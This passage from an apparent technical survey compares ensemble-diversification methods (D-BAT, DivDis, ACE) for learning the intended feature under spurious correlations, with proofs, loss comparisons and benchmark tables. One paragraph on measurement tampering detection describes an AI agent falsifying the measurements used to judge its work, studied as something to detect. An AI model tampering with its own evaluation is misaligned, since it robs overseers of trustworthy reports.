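Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. They train the first member normally, fix its weights, and then train the second. In a larger ensemble, each new member is penalized for agreeing with each earlier one.

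The loss may explain some of the instability. If two trainable members give an input the same probability, the gradient moves both toward one half, where the gradient vanishes. Small differences then determine which member changes its label. Keeping the first member fixed removes this tie.

Joint training sometimes worked, but it lost the simplest solution. In a two-dimensional task, one vertical cut separates the classes, while separating them with horizontal lines takes several cuts. Sequential training found the vertical cut and a more complex boundary, whereas joint training found two different boundaries that both seemed more complex than the vertical cut. This loss matters because the simplest feature may be the intended one, and nothing in the source data rules that out.

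The order of training is a separate choice from the loss. Benoit and colleagues built a sequential version of DivDis to compare the two penalties without also changing the order.

D-BAT trains its K members as separate networks, one after another, each in a full training run. DivDis trains all its heads in a single run, but D-BAT can start from a classifier that is already trained.

### The two-feature theorem

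*Agree to Disagree* proves that the method finds the second feature in a setting that matches the two-feature example. Suppose the first member has learned "predict B" with full confidence, and the target data consist only of conflict inputs (r = 1), half of each kind. The proof takes three steps:

1. The source labels settle two of the four cases. The second member must give label 0 to a cow on grass and label 1 to a camel on sand.
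2. For a cow on sand, the first member predicts 1, so the agreement loss is $-\ln p_2(0)$. For a camel on grass, the first member predicts 0, so the loss is $-\ln p_2(1)$.
3. The average of these two losses is zero only if the second member gives label 0 to the cow on sand and label 1 to the camel on grass. Its label then equals A in all four cases.

On the same target set, the mutual-information penalty favors a rule that calls every photograph a camel. Under D-BAT, that rule has an infinite loss if it is fully confident, because it and the first member both call every cow on sand a camel. D-BAT therefore needs no extra term to control label frequencies.

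The assumption that carries the proof is that the target data contain nothing but conflict inputs. If they also contain cows on grass, the penalty rewards the second member for calling them camels while the source loss rewards it for calling them cows. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, derive the best compromise for an input that occurs in both sets. If its density is $p_S$ in the source data and $p_T$ in the target data, the second member should give the source label a probability of

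$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,p_T/p_S}$$

In the two-feature example this equals $1/(1+\alpha(1-r))$. At r = 0.5 and α = 1, the second member still labels a cow on grass as a cow, with probability 0.67. At α = 4 that probability falls to 0.33, so the member gives the wrong label. A network that can tell source images from target images can avoid the compromise by behaving differently on each.

The theorem's wording is broader than its proof. It assumes the target data is uniform over all combinations of the two features and the label that never occur in the source data. A third of these combinations are not conflict inputs, because the features agree with each other and only the label differs. The proof averages over conflict inputs alone. By the formula above, the conclusion would still hold under the broader wording as long as α is below 3.

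### Three or more members

Two members can disagree on every input of a two-class task, but three cannot, since at least two of them must give the same label. If $a$ of $K$ members give label 1 and the rest give label 0, then $a(K-a)$ of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs disagree. An even split maximizes this number, so for even K the mean pairwise disagreement is at most

$$\frac{K^2/4}{K(K-1)/2}=\frac{K}{2(K-1)}$$

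With two classes and an odd number $K$ of members, at most $(K+1)/(2K)$ of the pairs can disagree on an input, which happens when the members split as evenly as possible. The maximum is 1 for two members, 2/3 for three or four and 3/5 for five or six, and it approaches 1/2 as the ensemble grows. Two independent members that each predict both classes equally often already disagree on half of the inputs, so a large ensemble cannot disagree much more than one with independent members. With $C$ classes, up to $C$ members can all disagree with each other on the same input.

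This limit affects what a third member learns. Suppose the first two members are "predict B" and "predict A", both fully confident. On any conflict input they give opposite labels, so the third member agrees with one of them whatever it predicts. If it gives label 1 a probability $p$, its average penalty is $-\tfrac12(\ln p+\ln(1-p))$, which is lowest at $p$ = 0.5. The penalty pushes the third member toward uncertain predictions on these inputs and doesn't help it learn a new rule.

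This problem remains with a third feature. Suppose three binary features each predict the source labels perfectly, and all eight combinations are equally common in the target data. If the first member predicts from the first feature, the second member minimizes the penalty by contradicting the first on all six combinations where the features are not all equal. A second member that predicts from the second feature contradicts the first on only four. The penalty therefore favors a more complicated rule, so if training finds the single-feature rule anyway, it is because networks favor simple rules.

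Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five members on Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office items in 65 classes. D-BAT ensembles were more accurate than ordinary ensembles, especially on Waterbirds. Benoit and colleagues later found no meaningful gain from using more than two members.

### The results of 2022

The main experiments use two members. In three of the tasks, a simple feature and a complex one are completely correlated in the source data. In Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own color. The "dominoes" images join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second picture, either a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST or a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the test images, the color or the handwritten digit is random, so only the complex feature predicts the label.

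For every task except Waterbirds, the researchers tried unlabeled data from the test distribution and from a different one. Depending on the task, the second kind consisted of digits outside the training classes, dominoes with other kinds of clothing or with pictures such as frogs and cats, or, for Office-Home, artwork instead of photographs. The table gives test accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, different unlabeled data |
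|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (ordinary training: 27.1%) |
| MNIST/Fashion dominoes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST/CIFAR dominoes | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% (ordinary training: 51.7%) |

On the first three tasks, ordinary training did little better than chance. The second colored-MNIST figure has a higher baseline because it comes from an easier version with five digits instead of ten.

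Changing the unlabeled data cut the gain on the MNIST/CIFAR dominoes from 23.3 points to 8.0, probably because a picture of a frog contains no evidence for "car" or "truck". Training the second member to disagree on a frog pictured below a 0 discourages reliance on the digit, but doesn't indicate which feature to use instead.

These target sets do not satisfy the theorem's assumption. A random digit matches the second picture half the time, so the mix rate of the dominoes test images is 0.5. The method can therefore work well outside the case the proof covers, at least with small networks and a tuned diversity weight. The researchers also used labeled validation images, in which the simple feature was again random, to choose the better member.

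Gains were smaller where no feature was completely correlated with the label. In the version of Waterbirds used here, the background matches the bird in 95% of source images. The figures are average accuracies, so they are not comparable with the worst-group results for DivDis. On Office-Home, the gain was within the variation between runs. The exception among the natural datasets was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%.

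A user can also keep both members and average their predictions. Where the members disagree, the average is close to even, which marks the input as unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as unlabeled data, and then tested them on CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary ensembles often gave these images a top probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's top probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on the known classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

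Ţifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) had already used ensembles that disagree on unfamiliar data for this purpose in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. Their score is the average disagreement between pairs of members. They argue against averaging the members' predictions first, because two members that both give a probability of 0.5 have the same average as two that give 0.99 and 0.01, although only the second pair disagrees. The score can hurt detection when the ensemble was not trained to disagree.

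### Other losses on single inputs

D-BAT's formula is one of several ways to reward disagreement on an input. The most obvious way is to negate the cross-entropy. If the first member predicts label $y$ and the second gives $y$ probability $p$, training minimizes $\ln p$. An earlier method for estimating target error used this loss, but Rosenfeld and Garg object that minimizing it doesn't necessarily produce much disagreement.

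For example, if $p$ is 0.01 on each of two target inputs, the members disagree on both and the average loss is −4.6. If $p$ is one in a million on the first input and 0.99 on the second, they disagree only on the first, but the average loss is lower, at −6.9. The loss also has its largest gradient on the wrong inputs. For two classes, its slope with respect to the output score is $1-p$, which is close to zero where the members agree confidently and close to one where they already disagree. With a fully confident first member, the slope of D-BAT's loss is $p$, which is largest where the members agree.

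Rosenfeld and Garg propose a different loss. With $C$ classes and output scores $s_c$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\ln\Big(1+\exp\big(s_y-\tfrac{1}{C-1}\textstyle\sum_{c\ne y}s_c\big)\Big)$$

This loss compares the score of $y$, the label to avoid, with the average score of the other labels. It is convex in the scores, and it is at least 1 whenever the second member predicts $y$, so a low average loss guarantees that the two members rarely agree. D-BAT's loss has neither property when there are more than two classes. For example, suppose the second member predicts $y$ with probability 0.19 and gives each of nine other labels 0.09. D-BAT's loss is then only 0.30 on the same scale, compared with 1.64 for the new loss. With two classes, the two losses are the same.

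In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, critics trained with the reversed cross-entropy disagreed with the classifier much less than critics trained with the other two losses. On average, Rosenfeld and Garg's own loss did better than D-BAT's by a small but statistically significant margin, although D-BAT's did very well on some datasets.

Marchant and colleagues came to the opposite ranking in 2025. They ask whether minimizing a loss also maximizes the quantity of interest, α times the disagreement on the target data minus the disagreement with the source labels. They assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. For an input that occurs in both the source and target data, the second member should change its label once $p_S$ falls below $\alpha p_T$. They prove that with ten classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss changes the label only when $p_S$ falls below about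 $0.56\,\alpha p_T$.

Their replacement is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is D-BAT's loss for a fully confident first member. In a rerun of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with the original code, it produced the larger gap between target and source disagreement in almost 80% of 130 cases. Minimizing it determines only the probability of $y$ and leaves the others free, so it does not always lead to the right label, although Marchant and colleagues state that it does for any number of classes. With three classes and $p_S = 0.9\alpha p_T$, for example, probabilities of 0.474, 0.263 and 0.263 minimize the loss, yet the member still predicts $y$ when it should not. Other probabilities that minimize the loss in this example do give the right label, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg's loss rules it out.

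Both comparisons used linear layers on fixed features as critics, so they measure how well a loss produces disagreement but cannot show whether it makes a network learn a new feature.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. They trained ensembles of 100 image networks on source data with completely correlated features. Without a diversity penalty, all 100 networks relied on the same feature: color in a set of simple shapes, ethnicity in the UTKFace portraits and pale skin in CelebA. They then added different penalties on unlabeled images in which the features varied independently. Two of the penalties push each member's predictions away from the ensemble's average, measured by absolute or squared differences. Another increases the KL divergence between pairs of members. The table shows the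 share of members that relied mainly on another feature as a result.

| Penalty | Shapes | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | 1% | 29% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 9% | 24% | 0% |
| Absolute distance from the average | 9% | 38% | 14% |
| Squared distance from the average | 16% | 37% | 12% |
| Mutual information, as in DivDis | 14% | 6% | 0% |

No penalty was best in every case, and most members always kept the original feature. The squared-distance penalty moved many members away from that feature but had the lowest accuracy on source data, at 72.9%, 79.8% and 65.1% on the three datasets, compared with 100%, 92.0% and 85.7% for ordinary training. Many of its members no longer fitted the source labels well, so some of their diversity came from errors. The comparison did not include D-BAT's loss.

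### Unlabeled inputs made from the source data

All these losses need inputs on which the ensemble members can disagree, and several groups have tried to create such inputs from the source data. For their two-dimensional task, Pagliardini and colleagues searched for a small change to each training point that made the members disagree. They report that this fails with deep networks on images, because tiny changes to the pixels can alter a prediction without involving any new feature.

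Scimeca and colleagues generated images with a diffusion model trained on the same correlated source data. If they stopped its training at the right point, some of its images combined features in ways absent from the source data. Longer training made the model reproduce the correlation. With 3,000 generated images as the unlabeled set, the best penalty for each dataset turned 11% of members away from color, 23% away from ethnicity and 9% away from pale skin, compared with 16%, 38% and 14% for real images.

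*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* uses blurred training images to help spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, flag unfamiliar remote-sensing images. The researchers first tested several kinds of distortion on five independently trained networks. Strong blur made the networks most uncertain while preserving the coarse layout of the scene. During training, they blur each image with probability 0.3. The heads learn the labels of the clear images and have a reward for disagreeing on the blurred ones, where $\bar p$ is the average of the heads' predictions:

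$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}D_{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the heads' predictions is zero when all heads make the same prediction. For two heads it is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so no single input can dominate training as it can with D-BAT's loss. But its gradient is zero when the heads are identical, so they must start out different for it to separate them.

The main comparison used three networks with five heads each. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. On the UCM aerial photographs, the disagreement term raised a transformer-based network's AUROC from 95.1% to 97.1%, while five separate networks reached 94.8%. The term added only 0.8 points for a convolutional network. Accuracy on familiar images changed by at most 0.1 points.

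These gains are in detection. The feature extractor was frozen, so the heads could only recombine its existing features. Blurring an image also does not create a conflict between two features that predict its label.

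## Disagreement on a chosen fraction of inputs

D-BAT's penalty applies to every target input, including those where the source labels already determine the answer. On those inputs, the penalty works against the source loss. ACE (Daniels et al., 2025) applies its disagreement loss to only a fraction of each target batch, so the members can agree on the rest without penalty. It selects the inputs on which the members are closest to giving different labels, assigns each input a pair of opposite labels, and trains the members on those labels.

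Before this loss was introduced, *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used the name ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", for an agent that plays a video game common in research on goal misgeneralization. The heads in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* disagree on blurred images, whereas the ACE loss selects new inputs for disagreement at every training step.

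### One update

ACE trains two heads on a shared feature extractor. Each update has four steps:

1. For every target input, compute the probability of each disagreeing pair of labels by multiplying the heads' probabilities. With two classes there are two such pairs.
2. For each pair, rank the inputs by this probability and select the top $k$.
3. Treat the pair as the correct labels for the selected inputs, one label for each head. A label that a model produces for its own training is called a pseudo-label.
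4. Compute the cross-entropy on these pseudo-labels, multiply it by the diversity weight, add the source loss and update the network.

The table shows a batch of ten target photographs, four of which are conflict inputs. Both heads still classify mainly by the ground, but head 2's predictions are less confident when the animal doesn't match the ground.

| Photograph | Head 1, probability of "camel" | Head 2, probability of "camel" | Head 1 "camel", head 2 "cow" | Head 1 "cow", head 2 "camel" |
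|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. cow on grass | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 2. cow on grass | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 3. cow on grass | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 4. camel on sand | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 5. camel on sand | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 6. camel on sand | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.080 |
| 7. cow on sand | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.060 |
| 8. cow on sand | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.270 | 0.070 |
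| 9. camel on grass | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.360 |
| 10. camel on grass | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.270 |

With $k=1$, ACE selects photograph 7 for the first pair and photograph 9 for the second. On photograph 7, head 1 trains on "camel" and head 2 on "cow". The loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 ≈ 1.02, which is minus the logarithm of the score in the table. Head 2 changes more than head 1 because the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a head's output score has magnitude one minus the probability of the label, which is 0.6 for head 2 and 0.1 for head 1. On photograph 9, head 2 moves toward "camel". Both changes push head 2 toward classifying by the animal.

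At this point the two heads predict the same label for all ten photographs, so their disagreement rate is zero. ACE can still rank the photographs because it uses probabilities rather than final labels.

On the same batch, D-BAT's loss would be 2.35 for photograph 4 and only 0.87 for photograph 7. It is largest on the photographs where both heads are confidently right, whereas ACE adds no loss for those photographs.

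In a simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use for their proofs, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\Big[m_{01}(x)\big(\ln p_1(0)+\ln p_2(1)\big)+m_{10}(x)\big(\ln p_1(1)+\ln p_2(0)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives label $y$ on $x$. The mask $m_{01}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is among the inputs selected for the pair "0 from head 1, 1 from head 2", and 0 otherwise. The mask $m_{10}$ does the same for the other pair. The loss reaches zero only when both heads are certain of their assigned labels, so a pair of heads cannot satisfy it with hesitant predictions.

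### From the mix rate to k

The user sets $k$ by assuming a lower bound on the mix rate. If $\bar r_y$ is the assumed minimum share of target inputs that belong to label pair $y$, and the batch has $N$ inputs, then

$$k_y=\lfloor N\,\bar r_y\rfloor$$

If the two kinds of conflict input are equally common, each pair gets half of the total bound. A total bound of 0.2 then gives each pair 0.1, or $k=1$ in the batch of ten. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 target images and total bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, which give 3 and 16 images per pair.

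Suppose the user sets the bound at 0.6 in the batch of ten, where the true mix rate is 0.4. Then $k$ is 3, and ACE also selects photographs 6 and 3. It would train head 2 to call a camel on sand a cow and a cow on grass a camel, which contradicts the source labels. A bound that is too low does less direct harm. Some conflict inputs get no pseudo-label, but a head that has learned to classify by animal from the other conflict inputs may still classify them correctly.

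Even a correct bound can be too high for a particular batch. At a true mix rate of 0.5 with equal groups, a batch of 64 has on average 16 inputs of each conflict kind, but about 45% of random batches have fewer than 16 of a given kind. On those batches, ACE can meet the bound only by labeling some inputs wrongly, so a bound slightly below the true mix rate is safer in practice. This problem doesn't arise in the proofs because they treat the whole target set as one batch.

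#### The schedule

ACE raises the bound from zero to its full value in equal steps, one per epoch (one pass through all the training data), so the first pseudo-labels go to the few inputs on which the heads differ most.

Daniels and colleagues trained with and without this schedule on six datasets with complete correlation. The schedule substantially improved results at low true mix rates when the final bound was 0.5, but gave only a modest gain when the final bound was 0.1. It probably helps because a rising bound stays below a low mix rate for part of training, so the heads can separate on real conflict inputs before the wrong pseudo-labels appear. The image models trained for five epochs and the text models for two, so the schedule had few steps.

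#### Unequal groups

An even split can fail badly on realistic data. In the Waterbirds target set, land birds on water make up about 40% of the images and water birds on land about 10%. With a total bound of 0.5, an even split would assign a quarter of the images to each pair. At least 60% of the pseudo-labels for the rarer pair would be wrong, even though the total bound is correct. The imbalance is greater in the researchers' version of CelebA, where the two groups make up 49% and 1%.

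For such data, Daniels and colleagues combine the groups under one total bound instead of setting a separate quota for each pair. The combined version did better on the three datasets with unequal classes, and separate quotas did better on the three balanced ones. The choice had a large effect, so a user needs to know something about the makeup of the unlabeled data as well as its mix rate.

The two-feature example shows another advantage of separate quotas. On every conflict input, the "both" rule predicts cow and the "either" rule predicts camel. These two rules can fill a single total quota but not two separate ones, because one of the label pairs never occurs. "Predict A" and "predict B" produce both label pairs, so they can fill both quotas.

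In measurement tampering detection, an AI agent may falsify the measurements used to judge its work. Daniels and colleagues assume that the agent never tampers when the outcome is truly good, so a one-sided version of ACE uses only the pair "good measurements, bad outcome". Without using any measurements from the untrusted data, this version came within one AUROC point of the best existing detector on one dataset and clearly beat two simple baselines on another. The existing detector scored higher on both datasets.

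### The case for hard labels

Nothing so far explains why the heads should separate along features that people would recognize. Daniels and colleagues base their explanation on self-training, in which a model is trained on its own pseudo-labels. Their argument depends on three claims, some stronger than others.

The argument is that hard labels push a decision boundary into regions with few inputs. The loss values support this. An input on the boundary has a predicted probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy is 0.69 whichever label it gets, while an input far from the boundary can have a loss near zero. If the boundary cuts through a dense cluster, many inputs lie close to it, and training can lower the loss by moving the boundary to where there are fewer.

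In ACE, however, only the selected inputs exert this pressure. An input on both heads' boundaries gives each disagreeing pair a probability of 0.25, so it ranks below any input on which the heads clearly differ. When the bound is well below the mix rate, inputs with clear disagreement can fill the whole quota, and nothing then keeps the boundary from passing through the unselected inputs. The argument is therefore stronger when the bound is tight.

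The claim that sparse regions separate human concepts is an assumption. Cows and camels fit it well, since few animals look halfway between the two. A concept such as "attractive", a CelebA label, fits it less well. Sparse regions can also separate unwanted features, such as grass and sand backgrounds, so a boundary in a sparse region might not follow the intended feature or any feature related to the task.

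Daniels and colleagues' version of the two-dimensional toy task satisfies this assumption by design. In Lee and colleagues' original, the target points leave no gap between quarters. Daniels and colleagues replaced these points with four tight clusters, one in the middle of each quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the quarters are one unit wide, neighboring cluster centers are 100 standard deviations apart. Success on this task shows that ACE can use such gaps, but gives no evidence that natural images contain them.

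Fixed targets should also make training both members at once stable. During an update, ACE treats the pseudo-labels as constants, so the loss on one head's output does not depend on the other head's prediction. D-BAT's loss lacks this property, and *Agree to Disagree* reports that training both members at once was unstable. Daniels and colleagues trained both heads jointly on all their datasets, which is evidence that ACE is stable enough to work.

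That evidence doesn't establish that hard labels are the reason. DivDis also trains its heads jointly, without pseudo-labels, and *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a version of D-BAT whose members train in parallel. ACE also fixes its targets only for a single update. It makes a new selection for the next batch based on the heads' latest predictions, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that pure pseudo-labeling has this problem. Earlier work countered it by using only confident predictions and gradually raising the weight of the pseudo-labels, and ACE's ranking and schedule have a similar effect.

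Spurious correlations increase the risk. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested two pseudo-labeling methods, STAR and ATDOC, on benchmarks that combined such correlations with very little unlabeled target data. Most of the existing methods it compared generalized poorly, some worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes the weakness of STAR and ATDOC to wrong pseudo-labels whose errors spread during training. Its own method minimizes the worst loss over a set of plausible target distributions, and was 38.9 points more accurate than ordinary training on Waterbirds.

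ACE is less prone to one version of this failure. If a classifier has learned to rely on the ground, ordinary pseudo-labeling labels a cow on sand "camel" and strengthens the wrong rule. ACE gives the two heads opposite labels, so in a two-class task one label must be correct, but it can still select the wrong photographs. Daniels and colleagues also cite a 2020 proof by Yining Chen and colleagues that self-training can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. The proof assumes that the classifier already favors the intended feature, but simplicity bias often prevents this.

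### Waterbirds with incomplete correlation

Most tests of ACE use complete correlation, but Daniels and colleagues also used the standard Waterbirds data, in which a small share of source images show a bird on the wrong background. A head that classifies by the background gets those images wrong, so the source loss pushes it back toward classifying by the bird.

In the first comparison, both heads were trained on the bird labels. Background accuracy is the share of test images on which a head's prediction matches the background. Worst-group accuracy is measured on the bird task.

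| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |

ACE's clearest advantage over DivDis is its background accuracy. Bird and background match in half of the test images, so a perfect bird classifier would score 50% on the background. DivDis's second head scores 72.9%. If it is right on all the matching images, it follows the background on only 46% of the conflict images. Under the same assumption, ACE with a bound of 0.5 follows the background on 81% of them. ACE therefore learned two distinct rules, while DivDis's second head learned a mixture. The two methods perform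 similarly on the bird task, and the difference in worst-group accuracy is within the variation between runs.

The bound mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis. About half of the target images are conflict inputs, so a bound of 0.1 is valid but very loose. With that bound, worst-group accuracy was barely higher than with ordinary training. This experiment did not use the schedule.

In a second comparison, one head trained on the bird labels and the other on the true background labels. Background accuracy rose to 94.8% for ACE with a bound of 0.5, 92.4% for DivDis and 91.8% for D-BAT, which suggests that conflicting source labels had lowered the background heads' accuracy. D-BAT's bird accuracy also rose, from 60.2% to 89.6%. Daniels and colleagues suggest that D-BAT's first member learned the background more cleanly, so disagreeing with it pointed the second member more clearly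 toward the bird. ACE with a bound of 0.5 still had the best worst-group accuracy, at 75.6%.

The rival methods score much lower here than in their own papers. *Agree to Disagree* reports 88.7% average accuracy for D-BAT on Waterbirds, compared with 60.2% here, though ordinary training differs by only 1.3 points between the two papers. The settings probably explain much of the gap. Daniels and colleagues used a diversity weight of 0.15 for D-BAT, chosen on the completely correlated version of the data, and they note that its inventors had found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They also trained each D-BAT member for half as many epochs as the ACE heads, with half the batch size.

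Lee and colleagues report that DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% when tuned on worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when tuned on average accuracy, compared with 67.7% in this table. Daniels and colleagues tuned under a stricter condition, without any target labels, but the table is still weak evidence that ACE beats a well-tuned DivDis.

When the correlation is incomplete, other methods can use the mismatched source images directly. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the source images that a first model gets wrong. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% when tuned on that measure and 62.5% when tuned on average accuracy. ACE reached 70.9% and needed no group labels for tuning.

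### Inferring the bound from validation loss

Because ACE depends heavily on the bound, Daniels and colleagues tried to estimate the bound from unlabeled data. They trained ACE with many bounds and compared the validation loss, which combines the loss on held-out source labels with the disagreement loss on held-out target inputs.

Losses for different settings are usually hard to compare, because changing a setting changes what the loss measures. ACE averages the validation loss within each group of selected inputs, so selecting more inputs doesn't raise it automatically. Suppose two trained heads have learned "predict A" and "predict B" and each gives its chosen label a probability of 0.98. Each conflict input then has a loss of 0.04, and so does the average of any group that contains only conflict inputs. If a group of two grows to three by adding a photograph on which the heads agree,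 which has a loss of 3.93, the average rises to 1.34. The loss should therefore stay flat until the bound passes the true mix rate, then rise.

The researchers varied the total bound and the bound for the smaller group, and estimated how the validation losses were distributed over this grid. The loss was a very strong signal of the true mix rate on the two synthetic datasets, which join images of digits to images of clothing or vehicles, and a moderately strong signal on Waterbirds and CelebA.

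Choosing a bound from this signal requires a threshold for how much the loss may rise. Daniels and colleagues select the highest bound within the 20th percentile of the estimated loss density. Elsewhere they describe the threshold as 20% of the range in validation loss, which can select a different bound. They call the threshold ad hoc because they chose it after seeing the true mix rates and the test results. It has not yet been validated on data that wasn't used to set it. The search also takes many training runs.

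Once the bound was fixed, validation loss was more dependable for choosing among checkpoints and settings. It correlated almost perfectly with ACE's test performance across five datasets. The loss on source labels alone was misleading, because lower values tended to go with higher test error. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate with methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, but such a detector would have to ignore inputs that look new but whose features still agree. For example, a photograph of a camel on an unfamiliar beach should not count toward the bound.

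## How much disagreement each objective assumes

ACE users must set a lower bound on the mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT have no such setting, but their objectives imply a level of disagreement. D-BAT's loss is lowest when two members differ on every target input. DivDis minimizes mutual information, which is zero when two members' predictions are independent. If those predictions are also balanced between two labels, the members differ on half of the inputs. The DivDis and D-BAT papers disagree about which goal is right.

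### Independence or opposition

Lee and colleagues object to plain disagreement as an objective because, in the extreme case, a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every target input but use the same features. Complete disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a member has learned anything new.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini and colleagues reply with an experiment on Lee and colleagues' toy task, where one class fills the upper left quarter of a square and the other the lower right. They fixed the first boundary as the horizontal line through the center, then rotated a second boundary from horizontal to vertical. The second boundary classifies the source data perfectly at every position. Disagreement was highest when it was vertical and so used the other coordinate. Mutual information, which they measured with the DivDis code, was lowest when it was diagonal and used both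 coordinates equally. They conclude that mutual information is theoretically the wrong measure.

The two groups reach different answers because they use different unlabeled data. Lee and colleagues' target points cover all four quarters, so r = 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues describe their setup as the same, but they drew unlabeled points only from the two quarters without source data. The horizontal and vertical boundaries conflict everywhere in those quarters, so r = 1. The values for both target sets follow from the areas between the boundaries:

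| Second boundary | Disagreement, r = 1 | Mutual information, r = 1 | Disagreement, r = 0.5 | Mutual information, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 50% | 0 bits | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| Vertical | 100% | 1 bit | 50% | 0 bits |
| Horizontal, labels reversed | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |

Each research group is right about its own target set. At r = 1, the vertical and reversed boundaries tie for the most disagreement, and the source labels rule out the reversed one. Maximizing disagreement then gives the correct, vertical boundary, while minimizing mutual information gives the diagonal one. At r = 0.5, the reversed boundary disagrees more than the vertical one. This is Lee and colleagues' extreme case, and here minimizing mutual information gives the vertical boundary.

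The extreme case stops being a problem at r = 1, as the photographs of cows and camels show. The reverse of "predict B" calls a cow on grass a camel, which contradicts the source labels. If the target set contains cows on grass, a member can oppose "predict B" on every target photograph only by treating target photographs differently from source photographs. If the target set contains only conflict inputs, D-BAT's two-feature theorem applies, and "predict A" is the only rule that fits the source labels and opposes "predict B" on every target input.

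### The penalties on the ideal pair

The ideal pair, "predict A" and "predict B", should have a low penalty if the objective is to find it. Its joint table has (1 − r)/2 in each of the two cells where the labels match and r/2 in each of the other two, and both members predict each label half the time. The mutual information is therefore

$$1-H(r)\ \text{bits},\qquad H(r)=-r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

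One bit equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693 in the natural units of the earlier sections.

D-BAT's loss is infinite if fully confident members agree on any target input, so the calculation assumes that each member gives its label a probability of 0.99. The loss is then 0.02 on a conflict input and 3.92 on any other, for an average of 3.92(1 − r) + 0.02r. The table also gives ACE's loss per selected input at the same confidence, with the bound split equally between the two kinds of conflict.

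| Mix rate r | Mutual information (bits) | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 3.53 | 0.02 | 3.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.95 | 0.02 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At r = 0.1, two members that have solved the task perfectly still have more than half the maximum mutual information. With balanced labels, they would have to disagree on half of the target set to reduce it to zero. Animal and ground conflict in only a tenth of the set, so the members would also have to disagree on four ninths of the photographs where the two match. Under D-BAT, they would have to disagree on all of those photographs.

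At r = 1, the mutual-information penalty discourages complete disagreement. The ideal pair disagrees everywhere, but the penalty falls if the members start to agree on some of the conflict inputs.

D-BAT's loss can also be lower for a second member that has learned nothing about the target data than for the ideal pair. At r = 0.5, a second member that gave every target photograph a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, about a third of the ideal pair's 1.97.

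### When no other pair has a lower penalty

Daniels and colleagues describe this mismatch using the theory of scoring rules. A scoring rule $S(p,q)$ measures how far predictions $p$ are from a true distribution $q$, with lower scores for better predictions. It is proper if the truth itself gets the lowest possible score:

$$S(q,q)\le S(p,q)\quad\text{for every }p$$

Here $q$, like the ideal pair, gives the correct value of both features on every target input. A penalty is proper if no other pair of members has a lower penalty than the ideal pair. Daniels and colleagues prove when each method's penalty is proper for two binary features.

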